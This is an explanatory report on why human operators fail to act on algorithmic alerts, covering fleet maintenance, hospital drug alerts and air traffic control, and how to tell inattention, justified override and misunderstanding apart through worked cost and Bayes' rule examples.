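# How operators respond to algorithmic alerts: telling inattention, justified override and misunderstanding apart

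## What an alert is, and why a response rate does not explain itself

An algorithmic alert is a message that a computer program sends to a person when it predicts that something has gone wrong or soon will. Prescribing software alerts physicians to drugs that may interact badly, bedside monitors alert nurses to a patient in trouble, and maintenance software alerts technicians to engines likely to break down. The program usually does not intervene by itself. The operator (the technician, clinician, analyst or official who receives the alert) decides what to do, and very often does nothing.

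*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studies a typical case, the technicians at a large American trucking fleet that had bought a tool to predict engine breakdowns. In weeks when the tool issued a high-severity alert for a truck, the technicians repaired that truck only 36.6 percent of the time. Harris and Yellen point out several possible explanations. The technicians may have weighed the alert against the cost of a repair and sensibly declined. They may have missed most of the alerts and acted on every one they noticed. Or they may have misunderstood how the tool generates its alerts. A manager needs to find out which of these is true to know whether the fleet has a problem and how to fix it.

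The 36.6 percent is a response rate, the share of alerts after which the operator takes the action the alert calls for. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to compute from logs of alerts and repairs. It counts every repair that follows an alert, including those the technician would have made anyway.

### From a risk score to an alert

The algorithm behind an alert normally computes a score from data (for the trucks, sensor readings and fault codes). The score is often an estimate of the probability that some event will happen within some period. Whoever configures the system picks a threshold, and the operator sees an alert only if the score passes it. The alert therefore leaves out most of the detail in the prediction. With a threshold of 5 percent, a machine with a 6 percent risk and a machine with a 60 percent risk set off the same message. Severity labels can restore some of the detail,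 but in the trucking fleet staff assigned the labels, not the algorithm, and they labeled whole categories of alert at a time.

Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. The people who set it may not be the ones who have to deal with the extra alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a patient-safety site funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a commentary's claim that developers of hospital software hesitate to remove alerts because a court might hold them liable if a patient came to harm without a warning.

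Suppose the operators in a workshop look after machines for a total of 20,000 machine-weeks. Faults develop in 200 of them, and the algorithm issues 1,000 alerts, of which 150 correspond to a real fault.

The base rate is how often faults occur, with or without an alert, which here is 200 in 20,000, or 1 percent. An alert that corresponds to a real fault is a hit, and the hit rate is the share of all faults that set off an alert, 150 of 200, or 75 percent. The other 850 alerts are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy machine-weeks that set off an alert, 850 of 19,800, or about 4.3 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a real fault, 150 of 1,000, or 15 percent.

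People new to the subject often find the last pair of numbers hard to reconcile. The algorithm raises a false alarm in only about 4 percent of healthy weeks, and yet 85 percent of its alerts are false. The reason is that healthy weeks outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so that even a small error rate among them swamps the hits. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

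With the workshop's numbers this is 0.0075 ÷ (0.0075 + 0.0425), which is 0.15.

The positive predictive value therefore depends on the base rate as well as the algorithm. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) kept an alarm's hit rate at 0.80 and its false-alarm rate at 0.40. They raised its positive predictive value from 0.10 to 0.90 by changing only the base rate, from about 5 percent to 80 percent. The same alarm can warrant a prompt response in one plant and very little response in another, so two plants with different response rates may have equally good operators.

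An alert with a low predictive value can still be worth acting on. Suppose an inspection in the workshop costs $400 and prevents a failure that would cost $5,000. If an alert has a 15 percent chance of being real, inspecting the machine avoids an average of $750 in failure costs. An operator who knew nothing else about the machine should therefore inspect it, although she would usually find nothing.

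An alert system also affects what operators do when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, from reliance, which is neither acting nor checking when it is silent. In the workshop, 19,000 machine-weeks pass without an alert, and 50 of them (one in 380) contain a fault. An operator who leaves machines alone in weeks without an alert is relying on the algorithm, however she responds to alerts. The response rate measures only compliance, so it cannot show how much operators rely on the algorithm.

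### Three explanations for an alert without a response

The simplest explanation is an attention failure, in which the operator doesn't notice or read an alert that was worth the effort of reading. This is plausible because operators can receive too many alerts to read them all carefully. PSNet cites a study in which the monitors at one hospital's 66 adult intensive-care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month, and another in which primary-care clinicians received over 100 a day.

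The operator may instead have read the alert and been right not to act. An override is a decision not to act on an alert after reading it. It is rational if it is the best choice given correct beliefs, the operator's other information and the consequences of each option. The technician may know that a sensor on this truck has been faulty since Monday, which is not in the algorithm's data. The truck may be due in the shop next week anyway, or every repair bay may be full. The alerts may also be poor. PSNet describes the vast majority of alerts from hospital ordering systems as clinically inconsequential and concludes that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. Wiczorek and Manzey make a similar point about plant operators, for whom ignoring an alarm that is probably false frees time for other work. A high response rate in such places would call for an inquiry.

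Hospitals publish "override rates" that count every alert a clinician dismissed, including those dismissed unread, so the rates mix attention failures with overrides as this report uses the term.

The remaining explanation is misunderstanding, where the operator read the alert and thought about it but made the wrong decision because she holds a false belief. Often the false belief is about the algorithm: what data it uses, what event it predicts, how accurate it is, what triggers an alert, or what the absence of one means. These beliefs make up her mental model of the algorithm. But the false belief can also be about herself. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The balance may differ in other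 settings, such as engine repair, but someone who ignores a good algorithm does not necessarily think poorly of it.

False beliefs and poor attention can also raise a response rate. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for signals on a display with the help of a warning indicator. Some students had an indicator with no validity. They partly adjusted to this, but kept responding to the worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. A response rate of 90 percent therefore needs explaining as much as one of 36.6 percent, though managers seldom investigate the higher one.

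### Cases on the boundary

The three explanations are easier to separate in theory than in a workshop. Some behaviour falls between them, and how one classifies it affects what one would do about it.

Rational inattention is the most important such case in economics. An operator leaves an alert unread because she correctly judges that reading it would cost more than it would save on average. Suppose a type of alert warrants action once in 1,000 times, and acting then prevents a loss of $200. Reading one saves 20 cents on average, which is less than the cost of a minute of a technician's time. In the logs this looks exactly like an attention failure, but the operator has made no mistake, and a louder alert would only waste her time. The idea can be tested, although almost any unread alert can be excused afterwards as not worth reading. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023) works out how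 demand for a tool that makes paying attention easier, such as a planning aid, should change with the money at stake if people understand their own attention and choose optimally. Experiments can then compare actual demand with that standard. The first experiment in the article had 1,373 participants on an online education platform.

Habitual dismissal is harder to classify. PSNet uses the usual term, alert fatigue, for busy workers becoming desensitised to alerts because they receive so many. The habit may well start as good judgment, when nearly all the alerts are worthless and a clinician learns to click them away. It does harm when she also clicks away the rare critical one. PSNet mentions a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts." By the definitions above,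 this was an attention failure if the physician did not read a warning that was worth reading. But behind it lay a belief, passed on by colleagues, that was probably true of most alerts in that system. Making the alerts more intrusive would address the inattention but reinforce the belief that led to it.

Mistaken beliefs can cause more lasting inattention. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) model a person who has a mistaken view of the world and ignores information that seems irrelevant under that view. Some errors then persist because the person never looks at the data that would correct them. An operator who has wrongly concluded that the alerts are noise will stop reading them, and so will not find out if they improve. An eye-tracker would record this as inattention, but fixing it requires correcting the operator's belief.

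An operator can also notice an alarm, have a fair idea of how reliable it is, and still choose badly. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, 56 people ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked a container as defective and they could not check it. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. When the alarm was right 70 or 90 percent of the time, participants acted on more than nine alarms in ten. When it was less reliable, their average response rate came close to their own estimate of how often it was right. Wiczorek and Manzey interpret all of this as a rational weighing of effort against benefit, which seems fair for the reliable alarms but less convincing for the unreliable ones. If an alarm is right 30 percent of the time, every repair loses points on average, so the best policy is to ignore all the alarms, not seven in ten. Participants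 also had no information for picking out the better alarms. The average response rate could reflect people repairing containers when their other task happened to be slack, or a mix of people who always responded and people who never did.

Finally, an override may be best for the operator but bad for her employer. Suppose the fleet judges a technician by how many trucks she keeps on the road this month. She may pass over a repair whose benefits would arrive next quarter, even if she is paying full attention and her beliefs are accurate. Harris and Yellen raise this kind of problem for the fleet they studied, including a version that involves reliance on the tool. A technician who used to repair too much, for fear of blame, might become less cautious once she has the tool, since the absence of an alert gives her "cover" if the truck then breaks down. They also note that technicians may act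 on the costs they perceive, which need not be the costs the firm pays. Whether an override is rational therefore depends on whose costs are counted, and an analyst has to specify this before counting rational overrides. If the operator's interests are causing the overrides, training and redesigned alerts will do little, and the employer has to change what it rewards.

### Frictions and mental gaps

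Economists have found the same puzzle among consumers, who lose a lot of money by not acting on available information. *Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) divides the causes into two kinds. Frictions are the effort, time or money it takes to get or use information, and include search costs, switching costs and rational inattention. Mental gaps occur when people start from a wrong view of the world or aren't thinking about a relevant feature of the problem.

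Of the three explanations for an unanswered alert, inattention can be either a friction or a mental gap. An operator who leaves alerts unread because reading them is not worth the time faces a friction, while one who means to check the alert screen but forgets has a mental gap, as does one who misunderstands the algorithm. A rational override based on private information is neither, because nothing has gone wrong when the operator has used all the available information, including some that the analyst lacks. Anyone applying Handel and Schwartzstein's scheme to alerts therefore first needs to establish whether the operators are losing anything.

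In their survey of the research, they find that most of the highly cited papers in the area either presume one mechanism and assume the others away or lump several together, and that most research does not tell the mechanisms apart empirically. They are writing about consumers, so their findings may not apply to every study of alarms. But researchers who study alerts face the same temptation. Calling every unanswered alert "fatigue", or every one "clinical judgment", presumes an explanation.

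Handel and Schwartzstein argue that the mechanism matters less for what they call allocation policies, which steer people strongly towards the better option through regulation or defaults. For those it is enough to know which option is better. The mechanism is essential for mechanism policies, which aim to reduce one particular friction or mental gap and otherwise leave people to choose.

### Three operators with the same response rate

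The invented workshop shows how much a response rate can hide. As before, 150 of the 1,000 alerts are real, an inspection costs $400 and a failure costs $5,000. We also assume that an inspection always finds the fault and prevents the failure. Three operators separately receive these same alerts, and each acts on 400 of them, a response rate of 40 percent.

The inattentive operator acts on every alert she notices, but she notices only 400, at random. Since 15 percent of alerts are real, her 400 inspections catch 60 faults on average, and the other 90 faulty machines fail.

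The informed operator reads all 1,000 alerts and has information about the machines that the algorithm lacks. She uses it to divide the alerts into 400 with a 33.75 percent risk of failure and 600 with a 2.5 percent risk. She inspects the 400 and catches 135 faults. She overrides the other 600, and 15 of those machines fail. All 600 overrides are correct, since inspecting a machine with a 2.5 percent risk costs $400 and saves only $125 on average.

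The misinformed operator also reads all 1,000 alerts. She mistakenly believes that an alert matters only when a gauge she watches herself is high, so she responds only to the 400 alerts where it is. Once an alert has fired, the risk is 15 percent whether the gauge is high or low. She selects alerts as carefully as the informed operator does, but her selection is no better than chance, so she too catches 60 faults and lets 90 machines fail.

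| Operator | Alerts acted on | Faults caught | Inspection cost | Cost of failures among alerted machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 400 | 60 | $160,000 | $450,000 | $610,000 |
| Informed | 400 | 135 | $160,000 | $75,000 | $235,000 |
| Misinformed | 400 | 60 | $160,000 | $450,000 | $610,000 |
| Acts on every alert | 1,000 | 150 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Acts on no alert | 0 | 0 | $0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |

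The totals leave out the 50 faults that set off no alert, which would add the same $250,000 to every row.

Suppose a manager thinks a 40 percent response rate is too low and orders an inspection after every alert. This is an allocation policy in Handel and Schwartzstein's sense, and it brings the firm's cost to $400,000 with any of the three operators. If the operator was inattentive or misinformed, the firm saves $210,000, and the manager doesn't need to know which she was. If she was informed, the firm loses $165,000, because she must now carry out 600 inspections that she had good reason to skip. The manager therefore needs to know whether the overrides were justified before giving even this simple order.

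Choosing a gentler measure requires knowing why an operator doesn't act on alerts. A louder chime could reduce the inattentive operator's costs from $610,000 towards $400,000, but it wouldn't help the misinformed one, who already hears every alert. An hour's explanation of why the gauge adds no information once an alert has fired would help the misinformed operator but not the inattentive one.

A manager who tracks what inspections find could identify the informed operator, because about 34 percent of her inspections turn up a fault, against 15 percent for the other two. But the manager can't tell the inattentive operator from the misinformed one by counting responses, faults or dollars. The misinformed operator inspects only machines with a high gauge reading, while the inattentive operator's inspections are spread across the alerts regardless of the reading. Without a record of the gauge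 readings, both operators' inspections look like a random draw from the alerts.

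## Working out how often operators should act

Whether a response rate of 40 percent is too low, too high or about right depends on how often a well-informed operator would respond. Calculating that benchmark requires three rates, taken from records of alerts and faults, and two costs.

### The calculation

The first step is to estimate the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In the invented workshop these are 1 percent, 75 percent and 4.3 percent, which by Bayes' rule give a positive predictive value of 15 percent.

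The second step is to find the action threshold, the risk above which acting is cheaper than waiting. An inspection costs $400 whether or not the machine is faulty. Waiting costs $5,000 multiplied by the risk of a failure. The two costs are equal when the risk is 400 ÷ 5,000, or 8 percent.

The last step is to compare the risk with the threshold. After an alert, the risk is 15 percent, well above the threshold, so an operator who knows nothing else about the machine should inspect it. Without an alert, the risk is 50 in 19,000, or 0.26 percent, so she should leave the machine alone.

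The benchmark response rate in the workshop is therefore 100 percent, even though most of the alerts are false. If all the alerts look alike to the operator, a reason to act on one is a reason to act on all. With a predictive value of 7 percent, the benchmark would be zero. A rate between these extremes can be best if the operator has too little time to handle every alert, or if she can tell some alerts from others. Suppose half the alerts carry a label and 27 percent of these are real, while only 3 percent of the unlabeled ones are. The average is still 15 percent, but she should now act only on the labeled ones, which are half the total. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of alert that operators can distinguish.

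A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet applies the same rule to the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. In the workshop, a failure costs 12.5 times as much as an inspection, so it is worth answering up to 11.5 false alarms for each real fault, and the operator gets fewer than six.

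### What reading an alert is worth

For an operator with no other information, reading an alert and acting on it saves an average of 0.15 × $5,000 − $400 = $350 compared with leaving it unread. Reading takes a few minutes at most, so leaving these alerts unread is an attention failure. The inattentive operator left 600 of them unread, and the resulting loss of 600 × $350 = $210,000 is the entire difference between her costs and the cost of acting on every alert.

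The $350 saving is sensitive to the base rate. If faults became about half as common, with a base rate of 0.51 percent, the same algorithm would have a predictive value of 8.2 percent. Reading an alert and acting on it would then save 0.082 × $5,000 − $400, or $10. If she takes 15 minutes to read the alert and look up the machine, and her time costs $60 an hour, she spends $15 to save $10. Leaving the alerts unread would then be rational inattention, even though only the base rate has changed.

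An operator who has her own information gains more from reading alerts, because she can skip inspections she knows are pointless. The informed operator's costs were $515,000 lower than if she had ignored all 1,000 alerts, or $515 per alert. For an operator like her, alerts can be worth reading even when their average predictive value is below the threshold. The $350 is therefore a minimum for an operator who uses her information correctly.

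The same arithmetic gives the value of the whole alert system. Without alerts, the workshop's cheapest policy is to inspect nothing and accept 200 failures, which cost $1,000,000. With alerts, 1,000 inspections and 50 missed faults cost $650,000, so the system is worth $350,000. If the number of false alarms doubled to 1,700, the inspections would cost $740,000 and the system would be worth only $10,000.

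People seem to underestimate this kind of loss. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which people knew how likely an adverse event was and could pay for a warning signal. They offered less for worse signals, but their offers fell by less than theory predicted. They did not fully adjust for the cost of more false positives when the event was unlikely, or of more missed events when it was likely. Neither attitudes to risk nor skill at Bayesian updating could fully explain this. Most alert systems watch for rare events, so a manager who made the same mistake would buy systems with too many false alarms, giving operators good reason to leave alerts unread. The experiment did not test this extrapolation from laboratory subjects to purchasing managers.

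### How much checking is enough

Operators also have to decide how much to check when the algorithm raises no alert. A full inspection in a week without an alert costs $400 and saves about $13 on average, so it isn't worth doing. A quick look at a gauge may be. If the gauge reliably reveals a fault, looking at it saves an average of 0.26 percent of $4,600 (the cost of a failure minus the cost of the inspection that follows), or about $12. The operator should look if it takes her a minute or two, but not if she has to walk across the site.

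If it does mean a walk across the site, an operator who makes no mistakes will never check a silent machine, and she will miss 50 faults. An investigator who looked only at those 50 might well call her complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this kind of inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even the best allocation of attention will miss some events. In their view, a low rate of checking is complacency only if it is below the optimal rate, which the researcher has to work out first.

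*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. Earlier research had concluded that people with constant, highly reliable automation became complacent. The model assigns a penalty to every way of dividing attention among the tasks, and the best division is the same however reliable the automation is. The researchers applied the model to existing data and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but became more efficient over time. Complacency ought to get worse as people come to trust a machine that rarely fails, so the trend suggests some other cause, perhaps that the participants were still learning how to divide their time. This conclusion depends on how well the researchers chose the penalties.

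### A model of attention with a machine's help

So far we have assumed that the operator either reads an alert or doesn't. In practice she can also decide how closely to inspect the machine afterwards, and an alert may change how much inspection is worthwhile. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt analyse this in *Human and Machine* using a model of rational inattention.

In the model, a person has to decide whether something is the case, for example whether a machine is faulty. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Her initial belief is the base rate, and she can reduce her uncertainty by examining the evidence. The more uncertainty she removes, the more effort this takes. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, as information theory does, and subtracts λ from her payoff for each unit of information she gains. A high λ might describe someone who is busy or tired.

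Her best policy depends on two bounds:

lower bound = 1 ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

upper bound = e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

If her initial belief that the machine is faulty is outside the bounds, she acts without looking at the evidence, leaving the machine alone if her belief is below the lower bound and repairing it if her belief is above the upper one. In between, she examines the evidence until her belief reaches one of the bounds, and then decides. If λ is 0.72, the bounds are 20 and 80 percent, so when she looks, she is right 80 percent of the time. As attention takes more effort, the bounds move together, and in the limit they meet at the ordinary action threshold. This threshold is 50 percent here, because both errors are equally bad, and would be 8 percent with the workshop's costs.

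Now she gets a machine-learning tool that examines part of the evidence for her, without any effort on her part. In the basic version of the model, the tool's information is accurate but incomplete. A negative signal rules out a fault, while a positive signal, which corresponds to an alert, makes a fault more likely but not certain.

The table illustrates these effects by applying the model's formulas to 1,000 machines, with the bounds at 20 and 80 percent. In the first pair of rows, 100 machines are faulty and the tool issues 200 alerts. In the second pair, 400 are faulty and the tool issues 480 alerts. In both pairs, the alerts cover every faulty machine.

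| Case | Machines she examines | Faults missed | Needless repairs | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faulty, no tool | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 10% faulty, with tool | 200 | 20 | 20 | 960 |
| 40% faulty, no tool | 1,000 | 133 | 67 | 800 |
| 40% faulty, with tool | 0 | 0 | 80 | 920 |

When 10 percent of machines are faulty, she examines none without the tool, because a fault is too unlikely. An alert raises the chance of a fault to 50 percent, which makes examining the machine worthwhile, so with the tool she does more work and makes some needless repairs. When 40 percent are faulty, she examines every machine if she has no tool. With the tool, an alert means an 83 percent chance of a fault, which is above her upper bound, so she repairs every machine with an alert and examines none. She saves all the effort of examining machines but makes more needless repairs than when she examined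 them.

Boyacı and colleagues prove in *Human and Machine* that the tool never lowers overall accuracy. In the basic model it never increases missed faults, but it can increase needless repairs. It can also make the person work harder when events are rare and attention is demanding, though not so demanding that she would ignore even an alert. In an extension, the tool is less reliable and its signals shift her belief only partway. Accuracy still improves on average, but missed faults can now increase, because someone who would have repaired every machine without the tool may leave some alone after a negative signal, and a few of those will be faulty.

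This is a problem for anyone who judges how well operators use a tool by their effort or by a single type of error. In the last row of the table, an operator acts on every alert without examining any machines. That is the best she can do given how much attention examining them would take, though an observer could easily call it blind trust.

The model is a benchmark, not evidence about what people do. It assumes that the operator knows the base rate and the tool's quality, and that she chooses her effort optimally. A press release from ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt are professors, went a little further and said that machine learning can "often" cause people to exert more effort. The proofs show when this happens, but only workplace data could show how often. The assumption that she knows the tool's quality is perhaps the least realistic for a new alert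 system. Boyacı and colleagues relax it in the later *Beyond the Black Box*, where a positive prediction is conclusive if the machine is good and adds nothing to the base rate if it is not. Explanations then matter because they affect how likely she thinks the machine is to be good.

### Probability matching

If alarms all look alike, people should respond to all of them or none, but in experiments many people respond to only some. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required continuous control, and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, through color (green, yellow or red) and sound. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called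 probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to all or none.

Matching gives poor results, although it sounds sensible. Suppose a needless response and a missed alarm are equally bad, and 75 percent of alarms are true. An operator who responds to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while one who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the workshop, where acting on every alert costs $400,000, an operator who matched would inspect 150 machines, catch about 22 faults and cost the firm $697,500. She would do worse than the inattentive operator, even though she had noticed every alert and knew exactly how reliable they were.

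The students may have had better reasons than this suggests. Like the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated plant, they had another task, and may have responded whenever that task could wait. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants came close to matching only when the alarms were unreliable, so matching is not universal. These participants earned or lost points for each decision, which may have made the best policy easier to see.

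A manager can mistake matching for good judgment. If 15 percent of alerts are real and a technician acts on 15 percent of them, she appears to be picking out the real ones. The manager can check whether she is by looking at the share of her inspections that turn up a fault, as with the informed operator.

### Crying wolf in air traffic control

Much of this research stems from a worry that people learn from false alarms to ignore true ones. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this "cry wolf" effect outside the laboratory, because radar records what happens before and after a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close.

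Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the records of 495 such alerts. Overall, 45 percent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent. For each alert, they established whether it was true, what the controller did and when. An earlier account of the work by Wickens and colleagues, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives a total of 497 alerts from five facilities, 47 percent of them false. In it, they explain that they counted a change in an aircraft's trajectory as a response and also recorded whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

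Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the extra non-responses were to true alerts, or that responses were slower at those centers. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Someone with only the response rates would have concluded that controllers had learned to ignore the system.

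The most natural interpretation is that controllers could tell which alerts were false because they could see the traffic on radar. The students in the probability-matching experiment had much less information for judging alerts. The all-or-none benchmark does not apply to controllers, whose response rate should fall as false alerts increase. Controllers' responses to conflicts that were hard to visualize support this interpretation. Their own view of the traffic helped them less in those cases, and they handled alerts less well, relying on the alert system more but being less likely to comply with it.

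The study does not rule out a modest cry-wolf effect. It compared false-alert rates at only five facilities, which may also have differed in traffic or staffing. The finding also does not extend to operators who have no independent view of the danger. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a laboratory study of cockpit traffic displays, pilots complied less as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, but they did better at the other task they were performing. Whether they were wrong to comply less depends on how important that other task was.

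Researchers also need a way to decide which alerts were false, and some ways are circular. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found that controllers at the American facilities they studied did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances at en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44 percent at facilities closer to airports. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. That method is reasonable for improving the alert system, but an analyst can't use the estimates to show that controllers were right not to respond, because the estimates depend partly on whether controllers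 responded.

Expert review avoids this problem. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false, so only about one in 158 was real. If missing a real conflict is more than 158 times as bad as responding to an alert, which is plausible when two airliners are involved, controllers should still respond to every alert they cannot quickly rule out.

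### How the benchmark goes wrong

Errors in the threshold probably come most often from the costs. The $400 in the workshop's accounts might cover only the labor and parts for an inspection. If the inspection also keeps the machine idle for half a day, at a loss of $450, acting costs $850, the threshold rises to 17 percent, and an operator who ignores every alert is right. The accounts can also understate the cost of a failure, which may injure someone or lose the workshop a customer. If a failure costs $20,000 in full and an inspection costs $400, the threshold is only 2 percent. The calculation is also correct only if acting prevents the failure. If inspections prevented only half of the failures, the threshold would be 400 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000), or 16 percent, and acting on the alerts would again not be worthwhile.

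Working out the break-even cost therefore helps as well. With a 15 percent risk and a $5,000 failure, inspecting pays as long as its full cost is below $750. A manager may not know the exact cost but can often say whether it is above or below that figure. Asking the operators can also help, since they may know about costs that the accounts omit. If the operator's own costs differ from the firm's, calculating a benchmark with each set of costs shows whether an operator with perfectly accurate beliefs would still make different decisions from those the firm wants.

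The base rate can also be wrong because good operators prevent failures, and the failures they prevent do not appear in a record of failures. The informed operator caught 135 of the 150 faults that set off alerts, so an analyst who counts breakdowns will find only 15 among 1,000 alerts and put the predictive value at 1.5 percent. There were so few breakdowns because the operator acted on the alerts, but the estimate is far below the 8 percent threshold and would wrongly suggest that she should have ignored them. For the inattentive operator, the analyst would count 90 breakdowns and get 9 percent, so the alerts look worse when the operator is better. This is a case of selective labels, where the operator's action hides what would otherwise have happened, and it also affects any attempt to judge her overrides.

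Operators can act to prevent an event even before the alert. Wickens and colleagues found this by examining aircraft trajectories before and after each alert. If they had counted only what controllers did afterwards, they would have recorded some of the most attentive controllers as unresponsive.

One way around the problem is to run the algorithm for a while without showing anyone its alerts, although operators will still prevent some failures by their usual methods. Another is to count both breakdowns and the faults that inspections find. This can overstate the number of failures prevented, because a technician who opens up a machine will usually find something, sometimes only a worn belt that would have lasted another year.

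## What measures of reliance and trust show

An analyst usually starts with the data the alert software records, and may add a questionnaire. Researchers designed most of the common measures to compare alert systems or to study trust, not to find out why a particular operator fails to act. We can check each measure against the workshop's three operators, because we know why each of them acts on only 40 percent of her alerts.

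### Override rates

The usual starting point in hospitals is the override rate:

override rate = alerts not acted on ÷ alerts issued

Calculating the non-response rate requires only a log of alerts and a record of what happened next. In the workshop, it is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60 percent, for the inattentive, informed and misinformed operators alike. It is one minus the response rate, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

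Clinicians at primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals also overrode 60 percent of the 24,849 drug-interaction alerts they received over three years, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013). The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, the people a manager would worry about most, and judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate. That figure may not hold for the other clinicians.

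Override rates and the share of overrides that are appropriate vary widely between hospitals. In the 23 studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts, and 29.4 to 100 percent of those overrides were judged appropriate.

Hospitals have traditionally taken a high override rate as a sign that the alerts are bad. Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2016), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, object that this assumes clinicians read the alerts and decide they are irrelevant. They think this is unlikely when clinicians get too many alerts, and that overriding then becomes a habit, triggered by familiar cues with little conscious intention. If they are right, a high override rate in an overloaded hospital is poor evidence about the content of the alerts, since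 few clinicians have considered it.

The warning has had little effect on what researchers report. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy.

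Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert. If fatigue caused the overrides, clinicians should override every type at a similar rate. In an earlier study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. This suggests that clinicians were misjudging those alerts in particular. If so, stating the severity of an interaction more clearly might help more than cutting the number of alerts. The comparison takes little work and is worth making, although a tired clinician may also skip some types more than others because of how they look on the screen.

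Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. They acknowledge that the definition is untested. It would miss an operator who had been inattentive since her first day. It could also classify the misinformed operator as fatigued if she formed her theory about the gauge in her second month and her decisions got worse from then on.

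### When a dismissed alert still has an effect

Override rates also depend on when the software stops tracking the order. A common definition counts an alert as overridden if the clinician completes the order, even if it is later changed or cancelled before the patient receives the drug.

When clinicians override an alert, they often say they intend to act later. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the override reasons clinicians can select are statements that they will do something later, such as lower a dose or order a monitoring test. Unless the alert itself offers a way to take that action, the clinician has to dismiss the alert and then remember to act.

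*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) gives a sense of how common such promises are. The alert, for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, fired 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides (88 percent), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some presumably did and others forgot, but all 650 count as overrides. Clinicians also asked for a reminder at the next visit 182 times. Counting these deferrals as overrides would raise the override rate from about 60 to 74 percent without any change in behaviour.

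Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) found in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* that studies define acceptance differently, and that some count an intention to monitor the patient as acceptance. A provider's first response to an alert can be especially misleading. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* cites research by McCoy and colleagues in which providers initially deferred 78.1 percent of interruptive alerts about contraindicated or highly toxic drugs. An analyst needs to follow those prescriptions over time to learn how many of the providers eventually took the advice.

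An alert can also be counted as accepted when the physician in effect overrode it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examines "accepted" alerts after which the order was back in the system within 48 hours. The study also reviewed 382 alerts for 20 frequently overridden medications and found only 28, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. When so few alerts are relevant, physicians may cancel an order to get past the alert and then enter it again.

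A trucking fleet faces the same choice when it decides how many weeks after an alert a repair still counts as a response. Trying several windows is a simple precaution. If the response rate rises sharply when the window is extended from one week to four, many of the apparent overrides were late repairs.

### Telling real alerts from false ones

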